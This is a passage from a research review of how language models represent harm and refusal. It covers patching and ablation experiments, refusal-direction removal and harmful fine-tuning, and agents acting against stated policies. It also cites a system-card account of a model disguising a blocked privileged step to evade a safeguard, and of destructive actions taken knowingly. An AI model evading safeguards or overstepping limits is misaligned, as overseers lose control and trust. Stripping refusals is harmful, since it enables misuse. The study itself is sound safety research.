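Reblitz-Richardson ran such a test in the patching experiment on Olmo 3, with its 42 pairs of matched requests. Copying the whole difference between two requests' activations from one run into the other changes two internal readings. The refusal reading is the activation's component along the refusal direction. The judgment reading is its component along a direction that separates approving from disapproving moral verdicts. Reblitz-Richardson wanted to know how much of each change comes from the model's representation of moral content, most of which forms in pretraining. That meant ranking the main directions along which moral texts differ from neutral ones, then copying only the part of the difference that lies along the top 1, 3, 8 or 16 of them. The result is a fraction,

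R(k) = (change from copying along k moral directions) / (change from copying everything).

In a toy model, the activations for two requests differ by (2, 2, 2), and the first two entries carry moral content. The refusal reading is the first entry plus three times the third, and the judgment reading is the sum of all three. Copying all three entries changes the refusal reading by 2 + 6 = 8 and the judgment reading by 6. Copying only the first entry changes each reading by 2, so R(1) is 2/8 = 0.25 for refusal and 2/6 = 0.33 for judgment. Copying the first two entries raises the fraction for judgment to 4/6 = 0.67 but leaves it at 0.25 for refusal, because the refusal reading doesn't include the second entry.

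Olmo 3 produced much the same pattern:

| Moral directions copied | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the change in moral judgment | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Share of the change in refusal | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

As the patch included more of the moral directions, the model's moral judgment kept shifting to match the patched content, but the effect on refusal levelled off after three directions. Copying along random directions had almost no effect. About three quarters of the effect on the refusal measure came from outside all 16 moral directions.

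The harm direction alone reproduced about a third of the change in refusal, roughly as much as all the moral directions together. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in Olmo 3 depends on harm and not on most of the other moral content that the model uses in its judgments. The second claim has better support than the first, because about two thirds of the effect comes from something other than the harm direction. This could be information about harm that a single direction misses, but it could also be the topic or the remaining differences in wording.

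Tracing the refusal reading back to its sources didn't identify the missing part. Much of the reading comes from attention heads, the components of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. The largest contributor supplied about 12% of the heads' measured effect, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. None of the ten largest contributors carried mainly moral content or mainly harm.

### How firm the Olmo result is

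The experiment covers one model, and its 42 pairs are too few to establish the gap between judgment and refusal. For a closely related measure of that gap, Reblitz-Richardson reports a difference of 0.21 with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.39, so the data are compatible with no difference. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that about 140 pairs would resolve the difference.

The evidence that refusal levels off is stronger. Its final value is 0.24, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.41, and the first 23 pairs and the 19 added later gave similar values, 0.27 and 0.20. But the judgment figures come from pairs that all the runs shared, so the replication tested only the refusal half of the comparison. In a separate ablation experiment, removing the judgment direction made Olmo 3 refuse somewhat more often, which makes the results harder to interpret.

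Both readings are internal, so a change in the refusal reading does not by itself show that the model refuses. Olmo 3 was a poor model for checking the link because it refused so few requests. Reblitz-Richardson gave it versions of the same task with increasingly bad intent, from planning a household budget to laundering the proceeds of an illegal sale, and it refused at most about 17% of them at any level. The model's refusals may depend more on how harmful a request sounds than on what the user intends, which would explain the low rate.

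On another set of borderline requests, Olmo 3 complied 77% of the time when it understood the moral content and 73% of the time when it didn't. If understanding drove refusal, it should have complied less often when it understood. This is only a correlation, but it does measure the model's behavior.

### Differences between models

Reblitz-Richardson repeated the patching on two other models and examined a fourth by comparing directions.

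| Model | Share of refusal's change | Share of judgment's change | Harm direction's share of refusal's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, main experiment | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Olmo 3 7B, at the depth used for Llama | 0.43 | 0.53 | Not reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.54 | About 0.66 | 0.38 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Not patched | Not patched | Not patched |

In Llama, refusal followed the moral directions as closely as judgment did, and harm alone explained less of the effect. A richer representation of harm might be mistaken for broad moral content, so Reblitz-Richardson built four harm directions from requests of increasing severity. These captured 21% of the moral content that drove refusal. Four directions built from positive and negative sentiment, which should be unrelated to refusal, captured 24%. Llama's refusals therefore seem to depend on moral content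 that these harm directions don't represent.

The contrast between Llama and Olmo is smaller than it appears in the main figures. With patching at the same depth in both networks, the moral directions accounted for 81% as much of the change in refusal as of the change in judgment in Olmo, and 108% as much in Llama. They still accounted for twice as much of the change in refusal in Llama as in Olmo, but how narrow Olmo's refusals look depends a good deal on where in the network one patches.

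Llama and Olmo also appear to decide whether to refuse at different depths. In Llama, removing harmful content from a request lowered the refusal reading in earlier layers but not midway through the model, although copying harmful content in at that point still raised it. In Olmo, removing harmful content still lowered the reading midway through. A patch applied after a model has decided to refuse can make information look irrelevant even though the model used it earlier.

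The evidence on Qwen is inconclusive. The moral directions moved its refusal reading more than harm alone did, which is evidence against a decision based only on harm. But the gap between refusal and judgment was 0.12 and could be zero (interval −0.04 to 0.25), and the estimate comes from only 19 pairs.

GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before it answers, and its decision can shift with that reasoning, toward or away from refusing. This finding is based on 7 harmless and 10 harmful requests. The only evidence that harm drives the model's refusals is the similarity between its harm and refusal directions.

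Reblitz-Richardson suggests that models whose refusals draw on more moral content may commit earlier. But there are only three clear cases so far, and they differ in size, training data and type, so the pattern could simply reflect a difference between model families.

### Recognizing an impossible question and answering it

Models can also recognize problems other than harm without acting on them. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) studied questions that have no valid answer. For example, the cotangent of −540° is undefined, but a model asked for it may answer 0. They asked whether such a model fails to notice the problem or notices it and answers anyway.

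Du and Hu collected answerable and impossible questions in mathematics and programming and compared the activations of 11 models before the reply began. A single direction in the activations ranked an impossible question above an answerable one 93.9% of the time on average. Difficulty explains little of this, because the method ranked hard questions above easy ones only 61% of the time. Yet the models almost never refused explicitly. In the samples Du and Hu examined for each model and subject, none of the 50 impossible questions produced a reply that was simply a refusal, although some replies pointed out the problem.

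Du and Hu removed the 100 directions along which answerable questions vary most, reasoning that these mainly reflect topic and format. The impossibility direction then had an average cosine similarity of 0.087 with the direction for safety refusals. Without this step, the average was 0.240, and one case reached 0.781. They calculate that about four fifths of the larger figure came from the removed directions. The near-perpendicular result therefore applies to what distinguishes impossible questions from answerable ones, and doesn't mean that the original activations have nothing in common.

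A low cosine might also reflect only the difference in content between questions about cotangents and questions about bombs. To measure something closer to behavior, Du and Hu computed another direction from impossible questions alone, comparing those where the model pointed out the problem with those where it answered normally. This direction had a cosine of 0.40 with the impossibility direction and 0.08 with the safety refusal direction. Pointing out a problem in the reply is thus partly related to recognizing it internally, but has little to do with how the model declines harmful requests.

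Son and colleagues found that refusals from ignorance and refusals for safety have similar directions, but the models they studied had declined the questions. Du and Hu's models usually answered, so the directions found in them represent a fact about the question and need not include any decision to decline. The two results are compatible if a shared mechanism controls refusals and recognizing an impossible question rarely activates it.

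Steering shows that the impossibility direction can affect replies. In Mistral 7B, adding it made the model treat valid questions as invalid, and subtracting it made the model answer impossible ones. The changes were 33 to 44 percentage points larger than with a random direction. The effects were less consistent in other models, and in one, neither adding nor subtracting the direction had a clear effect on mathematics. Even where steering worked, it rarely produced phrases such as "I cannot".

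Du and Hu describe the problem as a routing failure, in which the information exists but doesn't reach the decision to abstain. Alternatively, the signal could reach that decision but be too weak to change it, which would explain why strong steering works when the ordinary signal doesn't.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, found a similar split when an obvious cue in a prompt conflicted with an unstated condition on what is feasible. Probes detected the condition more than 88% of the time in two open models that often failed to apply it. Patching in activations from another prompt corrected one model's decision but had almost no effect on the other's. Li and colleagues also conclude that information about the condition is not routed to the decision, though only the result from the first model directly supports that explanation.

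### Refusal and the assistant's persona

Post-training gives a model a default character, usually a helpful assistant. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, tested whether refusals depend on this character in one Llama and one Qwen model. They computed a persona direction from the models' activations under instructions to be compliant and instructions to be noncompliant. Adding this direction cut Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%, and Qwen's from 69.0% to 31.9%.

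In Llama, most of this drop came from replies that were incoherent or otherwise degraded, which made up 56% of the total, while 42% complied with the request. An intervention that damages a model this badly could stop refusals without affecting anything specific to the persona.

To rule that out, Zhong and Li removed the component along the persona direction after adding it. Llama's refusal rate returned to 96.8%, while removing a random direction left it at 1.6%. This is limited evidence that the persona controls refusal, because they removed the component at the same layer where they had added it, which largely undid the original edit. Removing it slightly later, after other layers had processed it, is a better test, and it restored refusals to 85.9%, still far above the random control. The loss of refusals seems to depend on this direction, although the test can't show that the persona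 has the same influence in an unedited model.

The persona and refusal directions are only weakly opposed, with a cosine of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so the persona edit doesn't simply cancel the refusal direction. Restoring the refusal direction before the persona edit hardly helped, but restoring it afterward brought back some of Llama's refusals and all of Qwen's. Zhong and Li infer that the edited models still compute a refusal but don't express it.

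This is a reasonable inference from where the interventions worked. If it is correct, the state Arditi and colleagues identified is also not the last step before a refusal, because a model can be in that state and still not refuse.

### Help that comes with a warning

A model may also say that a request is dangerous and then answer it. The warning suggests that the model recognized the danger, but it may be a habit of style, just as the claim that yoga is dangerous may have been an excuse. Latent Guard's results are better evidence of recognition because the detector reads a model's activations rather than its written replies.

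Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, asked whether a tendency to please the user makes models comply with harmful requests. They fine-tuned three Qwen3.5 models on answers that flatter or validate the user, then gave them 296 harmful requests followed by text that urged them to comply by appealing to trust, praise or disappointment. They counted a reply as compliance if it gave usable harmful help, with or without a warning. Refusals fell by 7.8, 25.3 and 27.7 percentage points compared with the same models before fine-tuning.

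Without pressure, reducing sycophancy did not reliably make the models refuse more harmful requests. A training method that limited how much sycophancy the models learned made the largest model 53.5 points less sycophantic than ordinary fine-tuning did, but raised its refusal rate for harmful requests by only 1.7 points. The smallest model also became much less sycophantic, but it refused fewer harmful requests. Under pressure, all three models trained this way recovered at least half of the refusals they had lost, and the largest recovered about 95%.

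So the same harmful content can lead to different decisions depending on how the user asks and how strongly the model tends to please the user. One possible explanation is that the model represents the request as harmful but answers anyway to satisfy the user. Wang and colleagues call this an untested hypothesis because they did not measure whether the models represented the harm. Sycophancy training might instead have weakened that representation when the user applies pressure. Measuring how harmful the model represents the same requests to be, with and without the added text, would help distinguish the two explanations.

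### Agents that break a stated restriction

Agents are models that act through software tools, for example by editing files or sending data. Their limits often come from a policy in their instructions and not from training, unlike the limits covered so far. The step from recognition to action still matters, because an agent can recognize that a policy forbids an action and still take it.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, built scenarios in which an action was possible but against a stated policy, such as one requiring approval or consent. For each scenario, they asked the model whether to allow or block the action and, separately, to choose what to do next. The model sometimes judged that the action should be blocked but, when choosing what to do next, gave it a higher probability than the alternatives. This happened in 16 of 60 scenarios for Qwen3-32B, 35 for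 Mistral Small and all 60 for Gemma 3 27B.

The judgments and choices came from separate prompts, although the title suggests that a model outputs "block" and then acts. When Chen and colleagues put a "block" verdict into the prompt, the models' preferences shifted strongly away from the forbidden action. The models may often fail to apply a policy because nothing has prompted them to check the action against it.

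The information was still present in the models' activations when they chose an action. A probe trained only on activations from the judgment prompts also distinguished forbidden from permitted actions in the choice prompts. At its best layer in each model, it scored a forbidden action above a permitted one 76% to 88% of the time.

Chen and colleagues then steered the models along a direction that moved their judgments toward "block". This had only 1% to 4% as much effect on the models' choices as steering along a direction computed from the choices themselves. The second direction would likely have some advantage anyway, since the researchers derived it to change the choices. For a fairer comparison, they put the judgment and the choice in one prompt and kept the written verdict the same. Steering the judgment then changed the later choice no more reliably than random steering did.

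Replacing the judgment activations with those from a matching scenario with a different policy gave a similar result. The choice hardly changed when the written verdict was held fixed, but in Mistral the choice changed sharply when the verdict could change with the activations. The words "allow" and "block" seem to influence the action because the model reads them as text, while the internal state that produced them has little influence of its own.

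*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) examines agents that broke a restriction after correctly releasing an item that resembled the restricted one. In two Qwen3.5 models, deleting that earlier step removed more than 90% of the probability of the violation, beyond the effect of deleting an ordinary step. A probe could still distinguish the restricted item from an ordinary one after the earlier release, so the agents still represented how the item was marked. But the probe also scored the permitted item as restricted. It may detect features that the two items share, in which case it doesn't show that the agents represented which one the policy covered.

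The internal evidence on leading commercial models comes from their developers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes how a safeguard stopped an early version of the model from launching a process with elevated permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to get around it by disguising the same step, and a second safeguard stopped it. Such actions were very rare. During this and similar episodes, features associated with concealment, manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active. Anthropic took this to indicate that the model was aware of the deception even where its written reasoning was ambiguous.

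Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 also reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that it was aware the actions were transgressive as it took them.

Active features don't justify a word as strong as "aware." Researchers name a feature after the text that tends to activate it, so a model writing a disguised command may activate a concealment feature simply because the command conceals something. The features are better evidence that the model represented what it was doing than that it compared the action with the restriction. In the permissions case, the model's acknowledgment that the block was appropriate is more direct evidence that it recognized the limit.

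## What removing the refusal representation removes

When Arditi and colleagues ablated a single direction, their chat models refused almost no harmful requests. If that direction contained the models' boundary, and ablating it removed the boundary, an ablated model should also be worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and should no longer be able to state its old rules.

### The argument from ablation

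Many models refuse harmful requests when the direction is in place and answer them when it is removed. The argument's premises are therefore true of these models, but they show only that refusal needs the direction. Similarly, cutting the wire between a fire alarm's smoke sensor and its bell silences the alarm, but the sensor still reacts to the same amount of smoke as before.

The refusal direction could still represent something about harm by carrying the model's verdict on a request. But for any one token, an activation's component along a direction is a single number. That number can record that a request exceeds the model's limits, but where those limits lie depends on how the rest of the network computes the number. In Olmo 3, dozens of attention heads contribute to it, and ablation deletes only what they write along that one direction.

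### How much refusal disappears

Reblitz-Richardson ablated a refusal direction in three chat models and measured, before and after, how often each model refused and how accurately it judged 48 moral scenarios by choosing between fixed answers.

| Model and requests | Refusals before | Refusals after | Correct moral judgments before | Correct moral judgments after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, borderline and harmful | 25% | 0% | 75% | 73% |
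| Olmo 3 7B, harmful | 57.5% | 0% | 75% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, harmful | 100% | 0% | 87.5% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmful | 90% | 47.5% | 75% | 60.4% |

Olmo 3 answered most of the requests in the first row even before the ablation, so the second row is stronger evidence that its refusals depend on the direction. Llama still refused almost half of the harmful requests, so many of its refusals don't need this direction. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* also reports that refusals of harmful requests fell only partway, from 68% to 20%. A model that answers every harmful request may still decline others, since Joad and colleagues found that many refusals unrelated to safety remain after the ablation.

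Reblitz-Richardson tried removing three single directions from GPT-OSS-20B, and none worked. Removing one ended 4% of refusals, and removing another ended none. Removing the third ended 88%, but only by making the model's text incoherent, so counting refusals alone would have made it look like a success.

### Whether ablated models still recognize harm

After the ablation, new probes for moral content in Olmo 3 were still 100% accurate. This is weak evidence, because such probes may succeed by using easy word cues. The judgment test is more informative because the model has to use its moral representations to answer. The fall from 75% to 73% is a net change of one scenario out of 48, and Olmo 3's accuracy rose in the other run. A test this small could miss a modest loss, but Olmo 3 clearly did not lose its general ability to tell right from wrong.

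This may be because the refusal direction has little to do with the rest of what Olmo 3 represents. Projecting the direction onto the moral subspace leaves only about a tenth of its length. Activations also vary less along it than along at least 90% of comparable random directions, so deleting it removes little of what distinguishes one text from another.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tested whether models recognize harmful requests, which is a different task from judging moral scenarios. The main study covered 12 small models, three from each of four families: a base model, a chat model and a copy of the chat model with its refusal direction removed. In every model, a direction fitted to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts ranked a new harmful prompt above a harmless one at least 97% of the time. The edited models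 scored within 0.3 percentage points of the chat models. Directions fitted to the chat models also worked in the edited ones with almost no loss, so the edit hadn't substantially changed how the models represented harmful intent.

Superficial cues can produce scores like these. In one collection, every harmful prompt ended with a full stop and almost no harmless prompt did, so a classifier that saw only the final punctuation separated them almost perfectly. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation for this reason. The directions also separated harmful prompts from safe prompts that resemble them, with average scores of at least 97.5%. However, base models scored about as well as chat models, so the signal doesn't depend on safety training. It is therefore unsurprising that the signal remained after removal of the refusal representation, which is a product of that training.

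A ranking score can also stay near 100% despite small losses. At a threshold where 1% of harmless prompts cause false alarms, the published figures imply that a classifier based on the difference in means caught fewer harmful prompts in the edited model than in the chat model in all four families. In Llama, it caught about 70% instead of 83%. The threshold depends on only seven or eight false alarms, so these drops may be noise, but some loss of recognition is possible.

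How much information about harm survives also depends on the position in the prompt. Llorente-Saguer took recorded activations from the chat models, removed a direction computed in the same way as the refusal direction, and fitted new harm directions to what remained. Across the words of the request, the new directions worked about as well as those fitted before the removal. At the end of the prompt, ranking scores fell by 19 to 40 points, with Llama's dropping from 99.9% to 60.1%.

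Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the prompt group by whether the model will refuse. Ablation therefore removes much of what separates harmful from harmless prompts near the decision, while the information remains in the request itself. This is what one would expect if ablation cut the link between recognizing harm and refusing. But chat models refuse most of these harmful prompts, so the lost information may have been about refusal rather than harm.

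### When moral judgment falls too

Llama 3.1 did not follow the pattern in Olmo 3. Ablating the refusal direction lowered its accuracy on the moral scenarios from 75% to 60.4%. Accuracy averaged 74.7% after ablating random directions with a matched effect size, and stayed at 75% after ablating a persona direction. The loss is therefore specific to the refusal direction and not a general result of editing the model.

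Llama's judgment also declined before its refusals did. At half-strength ablation, its accuracy had fallen by about 8 points, but it still refused 90% of harmful requests. Reblitz-Richardson attributes this to the broad moral content that Llama's refusals seem to depend on. A refusal direction computed from such a model would include some of that content, so removing the direction would remove that content too.

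But accuracy can fall even if a model can still tell right from wrong as well as before. Suppose half of the scenarios describe wrong acts, and before ablation the model judges 75% of each half correctly. If ablation only made it more willing to approve, it might then judge 98% of the acceptable acts correctly but only 25% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy would fall to about 61% with no change in its sensitivity (d′). This would be a large shift, but overall accuracy alone can't rule it out. Separate results for right and wrong acts would show whether Llama lost moral knowledge or became more permissive.

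### Losses in truthfulness

Arditi and colleagues found that ablation had little effect on most benchmark scores but did affect scores on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Wollschläger and colleagues repeated this test on seven models, comparing the usual difference-in-means direction with one from their own search, which penalized changes to other replies.

| Model | TruthfulQA score without ablation | After ablating the difference in means | After ablating the more precise direction |
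|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

The more precise direction reduced the loss by 40% on average, so a good part of the damage came from something in the difference in means that isn't needed to control refusal. Ablating the ordinary direction therefore removes more than refusal, and an experimenter can't attribute every change in the model to the loss of refusal. This applies to Llama's moral judgment too, and repeating that test with a more precise direction would be a good check.

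Some loss remained in all seven models. The better direction may still contain unrelated information, or refusal and truthfulness may depend partly on the same representation, and the scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The second is plausible because answering a misleading question truthfully often requires rejecting its premise, which resembles declining a request.

### Models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests

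Fine-tuning can also remove refusals without editing any activations. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that this had little effect on their internal representation of harmfulness. Their forum summary says that the fine-tuned models view harmful instructions "as harmless", but this is a slip, since the abstract and the summary's previous sentence both say that the models still recognize harm.

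They also say on their project page that fine-tuning has little effect on how the models internally represent refusal. If so, these models still produce the signal that normally precedes a refusal but answer anyway. The abstract makes this claim only for harmfulness, and the claim about refusal is hard to reconcile with Asif and Amiri's finding that fine-tuning on harmful examples moved activations away from the refusal cone.

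*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) found something similar in three coding models. After harmful fine-tuning, the models complied with most harmful requests, but probes still ranked harmful cybersecurity requests above benign ones more than 97% of the time. The researchers trained a new probe for each version of each model. They note that the result shows only that the information remains readable, and that the original safety mechanism may have changed.

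We would also expect this result whether or not the models represent harm as such. To help with a cyberattack, a model has to represent the request as being about a cyberattack, so fine-tuning it to comply should not remove that representation. A probe may therefore be detecting the subject of the request instead of its harmfulness. A reply inversion test on the fine-tuned models would be more convincing, because it would show whether they still represent the request as something that could cause harm.

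### Where an ablated model draws the line

After ablation, compliance with borderline requests rose from 75% to 100% in Olmo 3, from 90% to 100% in Qwen and from 70% to 95% in Llama. This left few or no refusals from which to locate a boundary between the requests the models answer and those they refuse.

Models edited to remove the refusal representation may still represent the line between safe and harmful requests. Llorente-Saguer included the edited models in the test with safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, and the high average scores suggest that they still separate the two. But the safe and harmful prompts came from different collections and weren't matched pairs, so they differ in more than which side of the line they fall on. They can't show whether an edited model would place the line where the original model did.

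Reblitz-Richardson found that removing Olmo 3's refusal direction by a different method changed which harmful requests the model refused and raised refusals from 62 to 78 out of 100. The model refused 33 requests it had previously answered and no longer refused 17 others. All the changed replies were coherent, but the 17 that were no longer refusals opened with "Certainly, however" and redirected the user, so they may not have given the help requested. Ablating five random directions changed no decisions.

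Removing a refusal direction could increase refusals because the edit sets the value along that direction to zero, which need not be neutral. Suppose answered requests average −4 along the direction and refused requests average −1. Zero is then further toward refusal than either average, so the edited model should refuse more. This could explain the 33 new refusals but not the 17 new answers, so something else must also have changed.

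### Effects of unnatural activations

Ablation may produce activations that no prompt would, so a lost ability is harder to interpret than one that survives. GPT-OSS may have stopped refusing because the edit disrupted its later layers, as its incoherent text suggests. Llama's weaker moral judgment could have a similar cause, although the random ablations make this less likely. If Olmo 3 still judges moral scenarios well, it does so despite any disruption.

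This reasoning applies to a model's behavior, not to what a probe can read from its activations. An ablated model could still contain information about harm in a form that its disrupted later layers can no longer use. A probe would detect that information, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model still recognizes harm in any useful sense.

Zhao and colleagues found that unedited chat models sometimes answer requests that they represent as harmful, which is the same combination that ablation is supposed to produce. This doesn't show that any particular ablated activation would occur in an unedited model. But it makes the cut-wire account, in which ablation disconnects refusal from an intact representation of harm, more credible than it would be from ablation alone.

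### Asking ablated models about themselves

In the remaining sense, a model represents a boundary if it holds a rule that it can state. No one seems to have published an experiment asking ablated models which requests they would refuse or what their rules are. The closest is *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026), which asked models about replies they had already given.

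They forced ten chat models to begin their replies to harmful requests with a compliant opening, let them finish, and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" They measured each model's *recognition gap*,

gap = share of ordinary replies it claims as intended − share of forced replies it claims as intended.

Qwen3-14B had the largest gap, claiming about 87% of its ordinary replies as its own and 13% of the forced ones. On average, the ten models claimed 25% of the forced replies. When they disowned a reply, they mostly cited safety or their practice of refusing such requests.

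Nguyen and colleagues then ablated the refusal direction in six of the models, and the gap fell to nearly zero. The models may have lost a standard by which they judged their own replies. The gap could also have closed because their behavior changed, even if they still knew their old rules. If an ablated model would have complied without the forced opening, it could accurately claim the harmful reply as its own. In most cases, ablating a random direction also narrowed the gap, so part of the effect isn't specific to refusal.

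A direct test would be to ask an ablated model whether it would help with, say, making a nerve agent, and then make the request. If it predicted a refusal and then complied, it would have kept a description of a policy it no longer followed. A prediction of compliance would be harder to interpret, because the model might represent its changed behavior, or the ablation might just have made it less likely to give any answer that sounds like a refusal. Using neutral answer options such as "A" and "B" would reduce the second effect.

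*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) lists ablation among methods that increase models' reports about their internal states, and warns that the resulting reports could be more convincing without being faithful. Researchers could therefore ask the ablated model what the original model would refuse. If it described the original policy correctly but predicted that it would comply itself, ablation would have changed its behavior and its predictions about itself, but not its knowledge of the rules.

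## Whether models can predict their refusals and state their rules

Researchers have also questioned unaltered chat models about their boundaries. Some show a model a request, ask whether it would refuse, and then make the request. Others ask for the model's rule on a category of requests and compare the rule with its replies to such requests. Neither method needs access to activations, so both work on commercial models.

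### Predicting one refusal at a time

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested four models on 300 requests about ten sensitive topics, with three wordings of each. The requests ranged over five levels, from clearly safe to clearly harmful. Gondil first showed each model the request and asked whether it would refuse, how confident it was and how harmful the request was. Gondil then made the request in a new conversation, where the model could not see its prediction. A classifier sorted the replies, and partial refusals counted as refusals.

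| Model | Correct predictions | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 3.25 | +0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 3.51 | −0.42 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 2.40 | +0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 3.29 | −0.86 |

Llama has the lowest accuracy, although its sensitivity is about as high as that of the Claude models. The difference comes from its bias.

### Sensitivity and bias

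The hit rate is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted. The false alarm rate is the share of answered requests that it had expected to refuse. Gondil computes

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

bias = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)].

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A model that predicted refusals at random would have equal hit and false alarm rates, so its d′ would be 0 however often it predicted a refusal.

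Llama's figures correspond to a hit rate of 99.4% and a false alarm rate of 21.6%. The z values are about 2.505 and −0.785, so

d′ = 2.505 + 0.785 = 3.29

bias = −½ × (2.505 − 0.785) = −0.86.

Llama predicted nearly all of its refusals, but also many that did not happen. We can picture the model as estimating internally how likely it is to refuse, and predicting a refusal whenever that estimate passes a threshold. A negative bias means that the threshold is too low. With the same sensitivity and a threshold in the middle, Llama would have been right about 95% of the time.

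Llama's false alarms may be more common than these figures imply. On requests that it nearly always answered, only 68.7% of its predictions were correct, a false alarm rate of about 31%. That rate would lower d′ to about 3.0, so Llama would still discriminate well and predict refusal too often.

Claude Sonnet 4 made the same kind of mistake. In 60 of its 63 errors, it predicted a refusal and then did not refuse. It was wrong most often on "likely harmful" requests, the fourth of the five levels, with an error rate of 20.7%. On the third level, which Gondil had labeled borderline, the rate was only 9.0%.

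A model would make such errors if it predicted a refusal whenever it recognized harm, because models sometimes recognize harm and answer anyway. The models' own harm ratings were also the best predictor of their errors, though the correlation was only 0.27. This explanation does not fit every model, since Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 leaned slightly toward predicting that they would comply.

### Requests that a model only sometimes refuses

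Gondil grouped the requests by how often each model refused them when they were worded differently. On requests where a model's behavior varied with the wording, its sensitivity was 40% to 75% lower than on the clear cases. GPT-5.2's d′, for example, fell from 1.78 on the requests it consistently answered to 0.51 on those it usually but not always answered.

The size of this fall is doubtful. With three wordings per request, a refusal rate below 20% means no refusals, so a hit rate can't be computed. Gondil's correction adds half a hit and one case, which sets the missing rate to 0.5/1, or 50%. GPT-5.2 had a false alarm rate of 3.6% on these requests, which with a 50% hit rate gives a d′ of 1.80, almost exactly the published value. The figure therefore depends only on the false alarms and does not measure whether the model could tell refusals from answers.

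Accuracy is a safer measure here, and GPT-5.2's fell from 96.4% to 66.0% between the same two groups. Part of that fall was unavoidable, because a model that refuses one of three wordings but makes the same prediction for all three can be right about at most two of them. GPT-5.2 was close to this limit on the requests it sometimes refused. The Claude models reached 75% to 79%, so some of their predictions must have changed correctly with the wording.

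Gondil infers that models are rarely undecided because almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. But each request had only three wordings, which can only produce rates of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the experiment could hardly have found rates in that range.

The results also depend heavily on what counts as a refusal. When only full refusals count, GPT-5.2's accuracy drops to 56.8%, while Llama's stays at 79.7%. GPT-5.2 and the Claude models often decline part of a request and offer a safer alternative, and the question "will you refuse?" does not specify whether that counts. Some of the errors may therefore come from different definitions of "refuse".

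The models differed most in how well their confidence indicated whether their predictions were right. Sonnet 4.5 gave the highest confidence rating to 85% of its predictions, and 98.3% of those were right. Llama was right only 76.3% of the time when it was most confident, which is lower than its overall accuracy.

### Asking for the rule

Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models for their policies on 45 categories of harm. For each category, the model had to state its default response, when it refuses, when it complies, and whether the framing of a request matters. It then had to summarize its policy in one sentence.

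A language model sorted the answers by the type of rule they stated. An *absolute* rule has no exceptions. A *conditional* rule names exceptions, such as an educational purpose, and an *adaptive* rule also depends on framing, such as whether the request is fictional. Answers too vague to test went into a separate group.

Mittal then gave the models prompts from three existing tests and collected 47,496 observations. About four fifths came from SORRY-Bench, whose harmful requests also exist in thousands of reworded versions, including slang, misspellings and other languages. The consistency score for a category is

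score = (prompts on which the model did what its rule predicts) / (prompts for which the rule makes a prediction).

GPT-4.1, for instance, said that it would refuse every request involving threats and intimidation. It refused 72 of 207, for a score of 0.35.

| Model | Average consistency | Absolute rules | No testable rule | Refusals, original wording | Refusals, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
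| o4-mini | 0.80 | 20 of 45 | 13 of 45 | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 9 of 45 | 0 | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.29 | 34 of 45 | 0 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.25 | 36 of 45 | 0 | 56% | 19% |

### Why the scores are so low

Absolute claims account for 64% to 87% of the failures, depending on the model. If a model's stated rule is to always refuse, the rule is wrong every time the model helps, so its score can't exceed its refusal rate. DeepSeek's stated rule was to refuse all religious proselytizing, but it wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism when asked. All four models stated an absolute rule against advice on poisoning animals, and their scores in that category ranged from 0.21 to 0.72.

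Rewording then lowers the refusal rate, which lowers the score. Rewording explains only part of the low score, because Llama's stated rules were absolute in 80% of the categories, but it refused only 56% of the requests even in their original wording.

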